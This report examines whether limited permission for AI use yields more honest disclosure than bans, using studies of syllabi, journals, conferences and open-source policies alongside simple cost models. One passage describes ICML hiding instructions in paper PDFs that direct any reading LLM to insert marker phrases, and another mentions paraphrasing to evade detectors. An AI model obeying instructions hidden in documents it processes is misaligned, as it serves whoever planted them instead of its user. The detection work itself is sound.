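# Whether permitting limited AI use increases honest disclosure compared with outright bans

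## What counts as a ban, limited permission and honest disclosure

Teachers, employers, journal editors and software projects must decide what rules to set for generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images on request. A lecturer who sets an essay can ban chatbots entirely or allow them only for checking grammar. A conference faces the same choice for its reviewers, and a company for its staff. One common argument for limited permission is that people who may use AI for some things have less to hide, so more of them will say what they did. Testing that argument requires defining exactly what each rule forbids and how to measure whether people are more honest.

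University teachers have been moving from outright bans towards limited permission. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 31,692 syllabi from a large public university in Texas, covering 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education reported in *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) that by autumn 2025 the rules increasingly varied by task. Of the policies that mention each task, 79% forbid AI for drafting or revising, 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and 17% for editing or proofreading. Requests that students attribute their AI use rose from 1% of syllabi in early 2023 to 29% at the end of 2025.

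*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) counted blanket bans in 57% of syllabi at one small private American university in autumn 2023 and 23% in autumn 2025. Part of that drop comes from a change in the form teachers filled in. At first they had to pick one statement for the whole course, but from autumn 2024 they set rules for each assignment. The share of courses that forbid AI for at least something hardly changed (57%, then 59%), so the typical ban became narrower.

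Open-source software projects, which take code from outside volunteers, mostly permit AI use when they have a policy on it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of these policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 14.9% forbid it. Only 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub had a policy.

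Some large school systems have instead restricted student access to AI. On 2 September 2026, the NYC Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 pupils (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). High schools get five pilot programmes with named tools and time limits. According to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, pupils may use one mathematics tool for 20 minutes a week in class, and never for homework. Los Angeles blocked student access to AI on district-issued devices the same season. Schroeder (2026), in *Big School Districts Pause AI Access at School*, called such decisions a step backward.

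### What each rule changes

An outright ban forbids all AI use for a task. The file-server project copyparty has one: "Do not use AI / LLM when writing code", runs its policy, which Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, quote among 118 they collected. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.)

Limited permission allows some named uses and forbids the rest. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran an experiment with two rules for its reviewers, one of which was an unusually explicit version of limited permission. Reviewers under this rule could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but they could not ask it to assess the paper's quality, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest an outline or write the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim,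 Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rule's wording.

Permission to use AI may or may not come with a duty to disclose it. Deno, a project that maintains software for running JavaScript, requires contributors to declare AI help and adds that "there is no penalty for using AI tools". The security organisation OWASP warns that it may close or delete a contribution whose author fails to declare AI use. The database project ClickHouse permits AI and does not require a declaration. Hora and colleagues found a duty to disclose in 48.8% of the 281 policies they studied, which means that many policies permitting AI use do not require disclosure.

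Unlike permission, an amnesty leaves the ban in place and only reduces or cancels the penalty for people who confess. For example, a lecturer who has banned AI might tell the class that anyone who used it on the last essay can say so by Friday and rewrite the essay without a hearing. Using AI on the next essay would still be an offence. Tax authorities make similar offers to people who have hidden income.

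Disclosure here means a person telling whoever sets or enforces the rule that they used AI and how. An anonymous survey answer does not count, because nobody can act on it. Saying how the AI was used matters too, but rule-makers often make this hard. Hora and Robbes found projects that ask for disclosure only when the AI's share of the work is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". A contributor who let a model write a fifth of the code could stay silent in good faith under such a rule.

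### Four outcomes that can move apart

"People became more honest" can refer to any of four quantities. The simplest is the number of disclosures. The disclosure rate is that number divided by the number of people who used AI. Hidden use is the number of people who used AI and did not disclose it. The fourth is honesty about the uses that remain forbidden, which matters under limited permission because people can admit permitted use while concealing forbidden use ("understatement").

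Take an invented class of 100 people, first under an outright ban and then under limited permission.

| | Outright ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 30 | 70 |
| People who say so | 3 | 40 |
| Disclosure rate | 10% | 57% |
| Hidden use | 27 | 30 |

Honesty and concealment both rose, so the table supports two different reactions. A teacher who wants a truthful relationship with the class would be pleased by the 57%, while one who worries about marking essays without knowing who wrote them would see that the number of such essays rose from 27 to 30.

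Hidden use equals the number of users multiplied by the share who don't disclose, so it can rise even when the disclosure rate improves. If permission raised the number of users from 30 to 70, a hypothetical increase, at least 44 of them (63%) would have to disclose for hidden use to fall below the 27 under the ban. The result therefore depends on how much permission raises use. Permission plausibly does raise it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at a selective American college, who said they would use AI less under more restrictive policies. However, stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

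The table has no row for the fourth outcome. Suppose 20 of the 70 users also had a chatbot do something the rule still forbids, such as drafting the argument, and 12 of those 20 are among the 40 who made a statement. All 12 mention the grammar check but leave out the forbidden use. Then 28 of the 70 users, or 40%, have fully disclosed their AI use. The headline disclosure rate is nearly six times what it was under the ban, but nobody has admitted a forbidden use, whereas 3 of 30 users did under the ban. The teacher reading the 40 statements cannot tell which 12 are incomplete.

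Some of the rise from 10% to 57% is automatic. Let S be the sanction for a forbidden use, D the disclosure penalty (the loss of trust, credit or standing from admitting AI use, even where the rules allow it), and p the chance that someone discovers an undisclosed use. Under a ban, a person who admits AI use faces S + D for certain. A person who stays silent faces an expected penalty of p × (S + D), perhaps with something extra for the concealment. Unless discovery is very likely or the extra penalty is heavy, silence carries the smaller expected penalty. Limited permission removes S for the named uses, leaving only D for those who admit them, so people who would never have admitted these uses under a ban will disclose them.

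Permission also removes S from the penalty a person risks by staying silent, which complicates the optimistic view. Where there is no duty to disclose, a person who says nothing risks at most p × D. This is always less than D, so even a small disclosure penalty is a reason to keep quiet. An amnesty, by contrast, lowers S only for those who confess. All this assumes that people act only to minimize penalties, but some tell the truth even when it hurts them, and some conceal things that would do them no harm.

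Totals also don't show who is disclosing. Suppose the 30 people who used AI under the ban behave the same after the rule changes, with 3 disclosing, and 37 of the 40 new users disclose. The result is 40 disclosures and 30 hidden users out of 70, the same as the right-hand column of the table, even though none of the original users has become more candid. This is plausible, since people who wait for permission before using AI are presumably the most inclined to declare it. A before-and-after comparison of rates can't show whether permission made existing users more candid or only added new users who readily disclose. That requires evidence on what the same people do, or would do, under each rule.

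### How researchers estimate actual use

Disclosures are easy to count, but calculating the disclosure rate or the amount of hidden use also requires the number of actual users, which nobody records. Ling, Kale and Imas point out in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026) that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Researchers rely on a handful of methods, each prone to different errors.

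Text classifiers are programs that label a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on 50,156 peer reviews whose origin was known. The best commercial ones did well on reviews that were entirely human-written or entirely AI-generated. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged none of the fully human ones, though those dated from 2017 or earlier and may have been in its training data. But when a person had written the review and an LLM had only polished it, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results as AI-generated, and GPTZero 3.4%. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, if every reviewer polished, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

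When comparing rules, the direction of a classifier's error matters more than its size. A classifier that passes AI-polished text as human-written undercounts violators under a ban, because the ban prohibits polishing. If it labels polished text as AI-generated, it overcounts violators under limited permission, which allows polishing. The same classifier can therefore make limited permission look worse than it is.

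Hidden markers can miss LLM use but rarely flag it falsely. ICML placed invisible instructions in the PDF of each paper under its ban, telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers drew the phrases from a list of about 170,000 and estimated the chance of even one false match across roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, so a match is close to proof of LLM use. But a reviewer who pastes only their own notes into an LLM never exposes it to the instructions, and one who rewrites the output can remove the phrases without noticing them.

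The results of anonymous surveys depend on who answers and whether they believe the promise that no consequences will follow. Under ICML's ban, different methods gave very different results. The markers flagged 1.5% of reviews, 22.5% of reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey to having used an LLM, and Pangram classified only about half of a sample of reviews as human-written. These figures are not directly comparable, because the survey counted reviewers rather than reviews and left out those already caught. Even so, an estimate of hidden use based on the markers would be a small fraction of one based on the classifier.

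Indirect questioning tries to get around embarrassment, for example by asking students about other people. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but their answers about their peers put use at about 90%. The gap measures underreporting only if students judge their peers' use accurately. The Hechinger Report notes that students could be concealing their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both, and that they have long overestimated how much their peers drink. According to the University of Chicago, students in a follow-up survey largely attributed the gap to shame and worry about seeming incompetent. Their answers make underreporting more believable but do not show how much of the 30-point gap it explains.

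The other version is the list experiment. Researchers split respondents at random, show the first group a few harmless statements and the second the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask everybody only how many are true, so nobody reveals which. If the average count is 1.36 in the first group and 1.50 in the second, about 14% of people must have counted the sensitive statement. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as much AI-assisted cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates as direct questions had shown.

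List experiments do not reliably produce more admissions than direct questions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. The estimated share who had was 11.3% from direct questions and 14.2% from the list experiment, a difference that could be chance. The list experiment was also less precise, with a margin of error running from 9.7% to 18.7%, even though it used four times as many people.

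Sehgal and colleagues compared these answers with chat histories donated by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68.4% had used it on at least one study. The donors and the surveyed workers are not the same group, but about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the donors are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers had used it on a study, roughly three times the list experiment's figure. Lying may not explain the whole gap. AI assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, and a worker who used it once in some 1,700 submissions could easily have forgotten. With that many submissions per person, even a rare error by the program that sorted the chats could also mislabel a non-user as a user. The chat logs also cover only people willing to share them, and only one company's chatbot.

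Survey error can distort the comparison between rules even when the same survey is used under both, because people have more reason to lie about an offence than about something allowed. In the invented class, suppose an anonymous survey finds only 15 of the 30 users under the ban, but 65 of the 70 under limited permission. After subtracting the people who disclosed, hidden use appears to more than double, from 12 to 25, when it actually rose from 27 to 30.

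## The case for limited permission and the case for an outright ban

People who favour limited permission usually start by claiming that a ban changes what people say about AI more than how much they use it. Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, makes this argument about journals in *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026). She writes that reviewers already use AI quietly to summarise manuscripts, check statistics and improve their wording, and that forbidding this "simply pushes it under the radar, unregulated". She also finds the ban inconsistent, because publishers use AI to look for doctored images, plagiarism and the output of paper mills (businesses that produce fake research papers), yet tell reviewers not to use similar tools.

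A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI's Latest Casualty*, likewise predicts that reviewers under a blanket ban will use AI anyway and try hard to conceal it. But the same passage objects that a ban would "stifle AI uptake". Both could be true if some reviewers obey the ban and the rest hide their use, but then the ban would reduce AI use, as its supporters want.

Another argument is that disclosure lets an institution manage the risks. Security advisers often say this about "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* takes its title from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in September 2026 advised employers to try to reduce the risk because they could not expect to eliminate it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, an NCSC official says employers "can't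 hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", so they should discuss with staff which tools they want and set clear limits.

NCSC's general guidance on unapproved technology, *Shadow IT*, warns that if a manager punishes one employee, that employee's peers "will be reluctant to tell you about their own unsanctioned practices". However, this advice is about how to treat people who come forward. A manager could follow it and still forbid the tool, provided staff can get their work done some other way.

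Harish Peri, who runs AI security at the software company Okta, says in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* that bans tend to drive AI use further out of view. He says 52% of workers use unapproved AI tools. Okta sells products for controlling access to such tools, so it gains if employers believe him. The 52% also doesn't show that bans cause hiding, because a tool may be unapproved only because nobody at the company has considered it. In a separate survey that HRD describes, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance.

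How much an institution gains from learning about AI use depends on the harm it wants to prevent. An employer worried about leaks can move staff to a secure chatbot as soon as it learns they are using a public one. A lecturer who sets an essay so that students practise building an argument gains much less. If she learns that a chatbot built the argument, she can adjust the mark, but the student still hasn't practised.

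The last argument for limited permission is that people will disclose AI use when it is safe to do so. Vicario asks for "meaningful disclosure of AI use, without penalizing responsible behavior". Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences offer reviewers an "LLM usage form", where a reviewer could report, for instance, having questioned a model repeatedly to check whether a theorem was correct. They want reviewers to be able to disclose more than polishing their prose without stigma.

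Vicario's own article is a small example of what can go wrong. It carries a note that the AI model Claude helped polish the later drafts. Two readers wondered in the comments whether an LLM had written the article, and an editor who had seen the revisions replied that it had not, at least not entirely. The note may be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether it leaves out other AI use.

### The case for an outright ban

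Supporters of a ban can argue that it is easier to follow. A reviewer under ICML's ban mostly needed to know whether a tool was an LLM, though even this wasn't entirely clear-cut, since the rule excused inadvertent use through search engines and grammar checkers. Limited permission raised harder questions. Reviewers could use an LLM to understand a paper but not to assess its quality, and the rule didn't say whether checking a proof counted as understanding or assessment. Some reviewers who admitted doubtful uses told Kim and colleagues that it had been "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed".

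A ban also stops some people from using AI. Of the 609 reviewers who had not used an LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Many gave other reasons too, so not all of them would have used one under a looser rule. Still, this is evidence against the claim that people will use AI whatever the rule.

Some supporters of a ban care about more than how much AI is used. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, argues that scientists who see their work as a vocation can't delegate judgement to machines. A reader of Vicario's article wanted to "proscribe AI use for anything intellectually substantive". These arguments support keeping AI from judging papers, but limited permission like ICML's also does that, so they don't by themselves justify banning AI for polishing as well.

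Another common argument for a ban is that permitting some AI use makes forbidden use harder to prove. Under a ban, any sign of AI in a review is evidence of a violation. If polishing is allowed, a reviewer whose text looks AI-generated can say they used AI only to polish it. Saha and colleagues provide technical evidence for this argument. They tested ordinary AI-written reviews and also ran some through a paraphrasing step designed to evade detection. Pangram still labelled 92.8% of the paraphrased reviews as either AI-generated or mixed, and GPTZero labelled 86.7% that way. Either label would be evidence of a violation under a ban. But a "mixed" label can't prove a violation if polishing is allowed, and about 3% of the reviews that were only polished were wrongly labelled "AI-generated".

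Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows LLMs only for polishing. But they don't recommend a ban, and say they are not against LLMs in reviewing. A ban would also let some polishing through, though they treat that as a supposedly minor violation.

People who are permitted some AI use could also slip into forbidden use without planning to. A very small number of respondents to the ICML survey called permitted use a "slippery slope", and one thought that any of it "will mentally encourage being lazy". Of 723 respondents who wrote about what should happen if reviewers didn't comply fully, only 29 said that non-compliance would change their preferred policy. Some of the 29 wanted a complete ban because limits were unenforceable, while others wanted broad permission because unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

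There is better evidence that reviewers can slip from limited to wider AI use by accident than that they do so through laziness. Saha and colleagues found that an LLM may add new points to a review when the reviewer also uploads the paper or forgets to tell the model to preserve the content. ICML's limited permission allowed reviewers to upload papers to LLMs that met its privacy conditions. A reviewer could therefore set out to polish a review and unknowingly submit criticisms that the model had invented.

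### A model of the choice to disclose

Both views include a prediction about what somebody who has used AI will do when asked about it. A simple model shows when the predictions differ. It keeps S, D and p (the sanction, the disclosure penalty and the chance of discovery) from the earlier comparison, but S now applies only to people who confess. Those who stay silent face a larger sanction, F, if someone catches them, and lying carries some discomfort, L. A person who only wants to keep the total cost down discloses when

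S + D < pF + L.

Let D = 1, p = 0.1, F = 20 and L = 1. The units are arbitrary, but 1 might represent an awkward conversation and 20 a failed course. The expected harm from staying silent is then 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3.

Suppose the sanction for confessing AI use under an outright ban is S = 10. The user loses 10 + 1 = 11 by confessing and 3 by staying silent, so they hide it. If the rule permits that use, S falls to 0 and the user loses only 1 by disclosing, so they disclose it. This is the simplest form of the optimistic argument, and it works for the permitted use.

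Under limited permission, a heavy user might have a chatbot polish the text, which is permitted, and write part of the argument, which is forbidden. The expected loss is still 11 for full confession and 3 for silence, but this person can also admit only the polishing. Suppose that this halves the chance of being caught, because the admission explains any traces of AI, and halves the discomfort, because the person has told part of the truth. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is less than for silence.

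| Situation | Admit everything | Admit only permitted use | Stay silent | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI use, outright ban | 11 | – | 3 | Stay silent |
| Permitted use only, limited permission | 1 | – | 3 | Admit everything |
| Permitted and forbidden use, limited permission | 11 | 2.5 | 3 | Understate |
| The same, with S cut to 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Admit everything |

As the last row shows, the heavy user loses least by confessing fully once S is below 1.5. At S = 1, a user who confesses fully loses 2.

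In *I cheated, but only a little*, Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) found that people often do understate in this way. They suggested that partial confessions may seem attractive because they might ease guilt without a full admission. In one of their experiments, participants could earn money by overstating how many coin tosses they had guessed correctly. The researchers then told them that it was fine to admit cheating and that they would keep the money. HuffPost reports that 19% of the cheaters confessed, and 40% of those confessed only in part, so about one cheater in nine admitted everything. Partial confession was also more common among the confessors who had cheated most. Yet Peer and colleagues found that people who confessed in part felt worse than those who confessed everything or nothing. In the model, understatement is better than silence only if it reduces the discomfort of lying,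 so a heavy user who expected to feel worse would stay silent.

The experiment also counts against the simplest version of the case for permission. Confessing carried no sanction (S = 0), yet four in five cheaters stayed silent. In the model, the permitted user discloses partly because silence is risky. The threat of F = 20 accounts for 2 of the 3 points that the user loses by staying silent. Staying silent about a harmless coin-toss game may not have felt risky.

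That threat exists only if people have a duty to disclose. Without one, L is probably small too, since silence is hardly a lie if nobody asked, and most people would say nothing. Even with the duty, a disclosure penalty above 3 would again make silence the better option for them.

The result for the heavy user depends on how the institution treats partial statements. If a lecturer reads declared essays more closely than the others, admitting to polishing might double the chance of being caught instead of halving it. The expected loss from understatement would then be 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the heavy user would go back to saying nothing. The lecturer would get fewer misleading statements, but closer checks could also discourage honest students from disclosing if they feared a false accusation.

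Better detection can't easily replace a lower S. If S stays at 10, p must exceed 0.5 for full confession to beat silence, and 0.95 for it to beat understatement. No conference or university could count on catching 95% of violators and proving each case.

The same numbers also show how a rule affects the amount of use, since someone deciding whether to use AI will consider how to handle it afterwards with the smallest loss. Under the ban, the smallest loss is 3 for both light and heavy use. Under limited permission, it is 1 for light use and 2.5 for heavy use. These lower losses make AI use more attractive, which supports the ban's defenders. But limited permission also gives people a reason to keep their use light, because heavy use adds 1.5 to the loss, while under the ban it adds nothing.

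Two invented reviewers show the difference. The first writes in a second language, and values having an LLM polish her review at 4 and having it write the whole review at 5. Under the ban, she gains 1 from polishing and 2 from the complete review, so she has the LLM write the review and conceals that she did. Under limited permission, she gains 3 from polishing and 2.5 from the complete review, so she writes her own review, has the LLM polish it, and discloses this.

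The second reviewer writes fluently but has no time. He values having the LLM polish his review at 0.5 and having it write the complete review at 2.8. Under the ban, he would lose 3 by using the LLM for either, so he writes the review himself. Under limited permission, he would lose only 2.5 by having the LLM write the complete review, so he does that and admits only to polishing.

Permission makes the first reviewer more honest and more compliant, and the second less so. Whether it helps overall depends on how many reviewers resemble each of them, which we can't determine from the model. An institution with a ban could also try to deter heavy use by punishing it more severely than polishing, but it would have to tell the two apart, which is the same detection problem that limited permission has.

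### What the economics of self-reporting adds

Economists have studied this choice since at least the 1980s, often for firms that pollute. In *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, Harford (1987) modelled a firm that must meet a pollution standard and report its pollution, when the authorities can't perfectly enforce either requirement. A reviewer who is allowed limited AI use and must disclose it is in a similar position, because only some use is acceptable and the organisers rely partly on the reviewer to say which kind occurred.

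Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how an authority should design enforcement when people can report their own harmful acts. In their analysis, self-reporting saves the authority the money it would have spent detecting the people who come forward. Those people also bear less risk, because they accept a certain sanction in place of an uncertain one.

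The example above shows how an institution could get these advantages without encouraging violations. Under the outright ban, a violator who stays silent has an expected loss of 3. If the lecturer reduces the sanction for confessing from 10 to just under 2, a violator who confesses loses just under 3 in total, so every violator has a reason to come forward. The expected loss from breaking the ban is almost the same as before, so hardly anyone who was obeying it has a new reason to stop. Violators who dislike risk might even accept a sanction somewhat above 2 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of 20.

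This arrangement is a standing amnesty. It doesn't require permitting any AI use, and it can even prevent students from understating their use. Suppose every admission under the ban carries the same sanction of about 2. A heavy user who admits only to polishing faces a total of about 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 3 for telling the whole truth. Limited permission encourages understatement because admitting the permitted part carries no sanction. If the lecturer punished polishing lightly and ghostwriting heavily, as many people would think fair, students could have a reason to understate their use under the ban too.

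Reporting can also allow someone to repair the damage. In a 1999 model by the economist Robert Innes, a firm that has a pollution accident always cleans up if it can self-report, and otherwise cleans up only if an inspector audits it. A conference that learns in time that an LLM wrote a review could find another reviewer under either rule, if the original reviewer has a reason to confess before the decision on the paper.

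*Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* covers cases where disclosed information is valuable in itself, for example to people whom a firm's emissions might harm. Policymakers then face a trade-off between getting truthful reports and deterring emissions. The last row of the table shows the same trade-off. Cutting S to 1 persuades the heavy user to confess everything, but it also lowers the expected loss from heavy use from 2.5 to 2, so a few more people will find heavy use worthwhile. Cutting S to just under 1.5 would also persuade the user to confess, with almost no loss of deterrence. But no real institution knows these values precisely enough to find that point, and they differ between users.

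*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a model closer to AI use, comparing two regimes for a platform that hosts other people's content. In one, the platform relies only on a program that detects AI-generated material. In the other, creators must label such material themselves, and the platform penalises those it catches failing to do so. The model assumes that the detector is equally accurate under both regimes and equally likely to misjudge human and AI work. These simplifications are reasonable for a model about labelling, but poor for comparing an outright ban with limited permission. Telling AI-polished text from AI-generated text is harder than finding out whether a person used AI at all, so a fair comparison would have to give the ban a higher p.

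### Where the two views divide

Supporters of limited permission and supporters of a ban can agree on the model but favor different rules because they expect different values for its terms. They disagree on four points.

1. Whether fear of the sanction is what keeps people silent. Permission removes S. If D is the larger obstacle, people will go on hiding even what they are allowed to do. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Peer Review in the Era of AI* (2025) cites a survey by the publishing-services company Cactus Communications in which many researchers still equated AI use with misconduct, and says that this makes them hesitate to be open. A change in the rules might weaken that belief over time, but it wouldn't do so on the day the new rule took effect.

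2. Whether permission makes people more honest about the uses that remain forbidden. The model gives no reason to expect it, since S for those uses stays at 10. An optimist could reply that people who feel trusted find lying more uncomfortable. But L would have to rise from 1 to more than 9 before the heavy user preferred full confession to silence, and to more than 18 before full confession beat understatement.

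3. Whether total use grows, and which kind. Among reviewers whom ICML assigned to a rule at random, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited permission, as Kim and colleagues report. Some growth in polishing is exactly what supporters of permission intend. The dispute is about whether forbidden use grows with it, or shrinks because people settle for the permitted kind.

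4. Whether honesty depends on detection. Many ICML respondents wanted conferences to stop policing LLM use and hold reviewers responsible for whatever they sign. In the model, if p is 0, the permitted user is indifferent between disclosure and silence (both cost 1), and the heavy user stays silent even with S cut to 1. Limited permission therefore needs some way of catching people just as a ban does. Some respondents proposed that conferences provide their own LLM and log what reviewers ask it, although reviewers could still use another one. Detection may also work better on long documents. The NeurIPS 2026 conference rejected 178 submissions to its position-paper track, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram had labelled a large share of their passages as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think it improbable that a paper which was only polished would have more than half its passages wrongly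 flagged, as long as the errors are independent. If an author's style triggers the same error again and again, that protection disappears.

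## The view that stigma, not the rule, keeps people silent

A third view is that people hide AI use mainly because admitting it makes others trust them less, whatever the rules allow. If so, most of them will stay silent even when AI use is permitted. Scientific journals provide a test of this view, because almost all of those with an AI policy allow authors some AI use and require them to disclose it.

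### What authors disclose when journals allow AI

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They identified an AI policy at about 70% of the journals as of January 2025. Of those journals, 3,556 (99%) allowed authors to use AI but required them to disclose it, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu could not identify a policy for the other 1,529.

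He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards for statements that AI had helped with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

They estimated actual use from the adjectives in abstracts. Language models favour some adjectives more than human writers do, so the mix of adjectives in a large batch of abstracts gives a rough idea of how much of the batch is AI text. For a single word, the arithmetic is

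observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency,

where a is the AI share. Suppose that human authors use "intricate" once per 1,000 abstracts and a chatbot uses it ten times. If the word turns up 2.8 times per 1,000, then a is 0.2. He and Bu looked for the value of a that best fitted all the adjectives together. Three other methods, one of them a commercial detector, showed similar trends.

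By early 2025, the estimated AI share was roughly 17%. He and Bu report about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI.

That ratio is quite uncertain. The 76 papers made their statements in the methods or acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few ask for it in the submission form or cover letter, so the true disclosure rate was probably higher. The word-frequency method can also misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text. And He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the silent authors may have submitted before there was a rule.

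He and Bu's data included only 27 bans, too few to compare strict journals with permissive ones, so they grouped all the journals that had a policy and compared them with those that had none. AI use grew at about the same rate in both groups. Disclosure rates did not differ significantly, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. A written duty to disclose seems to have had little effect by itself, at least in its first two years.

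The headline in Times Higher Education blames stigma, but He and Bu are more cautious. They mention authors' fears for their reputation alongside poor awareness of the policies and doubt about which uses need disclosing. In the model of the choice to disclose, an author who used AI as the rules allow will disclose it when

D < pF + L.

Widespread silence could mean that the disclosure penalty, D, is large. It could also mean that nobody checks (p is close to 0), or that authors don't think of a missing statement as a lie (L is close to 0). Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about D itself.

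### How much trust an admission costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured the loss of trust from disclosing AI use in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). Verdict describes the study as 13 experiments with over 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Reimann says in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that the effect appeared even among people who used AI frequently.

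Schilke and Reimann found a penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This counts against the hope of some journals and employers that requiring everyone to disclose will make admissions look routine. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

They also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This is a reason to disclose, but a weak one if exposure is unlikely. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, someone who cared only about trust would still do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure were above one half.

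Part of the penalty seems to be specific to AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people saw employees helped by AI as less competent, motivated and hireable than employees helped by another person (reported in Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*). Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 Americans who were not researchers about scientists who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found using the model less morally acceptable, expected worse work from it, and trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, points out that participants weren't told whether the scientist had checked the output. Editors and reviewers might also judge differently from lay people.

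If permission makes AI use respectable, the penalty for disclosing it should be smaller where the rules are looser. An experiment that Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran in spring 2026 with 961 American knowledge workers offers some evidence on this. Everyone read the same email summarising a business proposal, supposedly from the same colleague. Those who also saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. When the colleague said AI saved time, 43% would recommend them, compared with 51% when the colleague said it supported the team and client. Both figures were lower than for a colleague who didn't mention AI.

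Atlassian also asked participants to rate their own team's norms on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among participants whose workplaces celebrated AI, the tendency to see the AI user as lazy almost vanished, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than a colleague who disclosed nothing.

This suggests that the penalty depends on the workplace, but it doesn't show that changing a rule would reduce it. Atlassian could not assign people to teams at random, and it says that workplaces that celebrate AI are mostly in technology-oriented industries and functions, where staff may already have liked AI. Leaders in those workplaces also use AI openly and praise good results, which goes well beyond permitting it, so a company that only lifts its ban shouldn't expect the same effect. Atlassian's advice that leaders should promote AI also suits its interests as a software company.

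In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 workers, roughly three in four said they were open about their AI use with their manager and peers. Some of the others may have hidden their use from the survey too, and telling a manager "I use ChatGPT a lot" is easier than attaching a note to a particular piece of work. Still, stigma doesn't necessarily silence most people, even when it carries a large penalty.

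The size of the penalty also depends on what a person admits. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers' trust fell when an article carried a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it carried a single line. About two-thirds of the same readers said they preferred the detailed version. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), people gave research abstracts the highest marks for clarity when a person had written them and an LLM had edited them. Abstracts that an LLM had written alone got the lowest marks for quality and trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that readers speculated about who or what had written a text when there was no disclosure, so disclosing could raise trust.

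An author risks little by admitting to using AI for polishing, but more by admitting that a model wrote the abstract. This gives authors a reason to disclose small uses and leave out large ones, even where the rules allow both.

### Where most authors disclose

Computer scientists disclose far more often than He and Bu's figures suggest. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Neither conference enforced its disclosure policy strictly.

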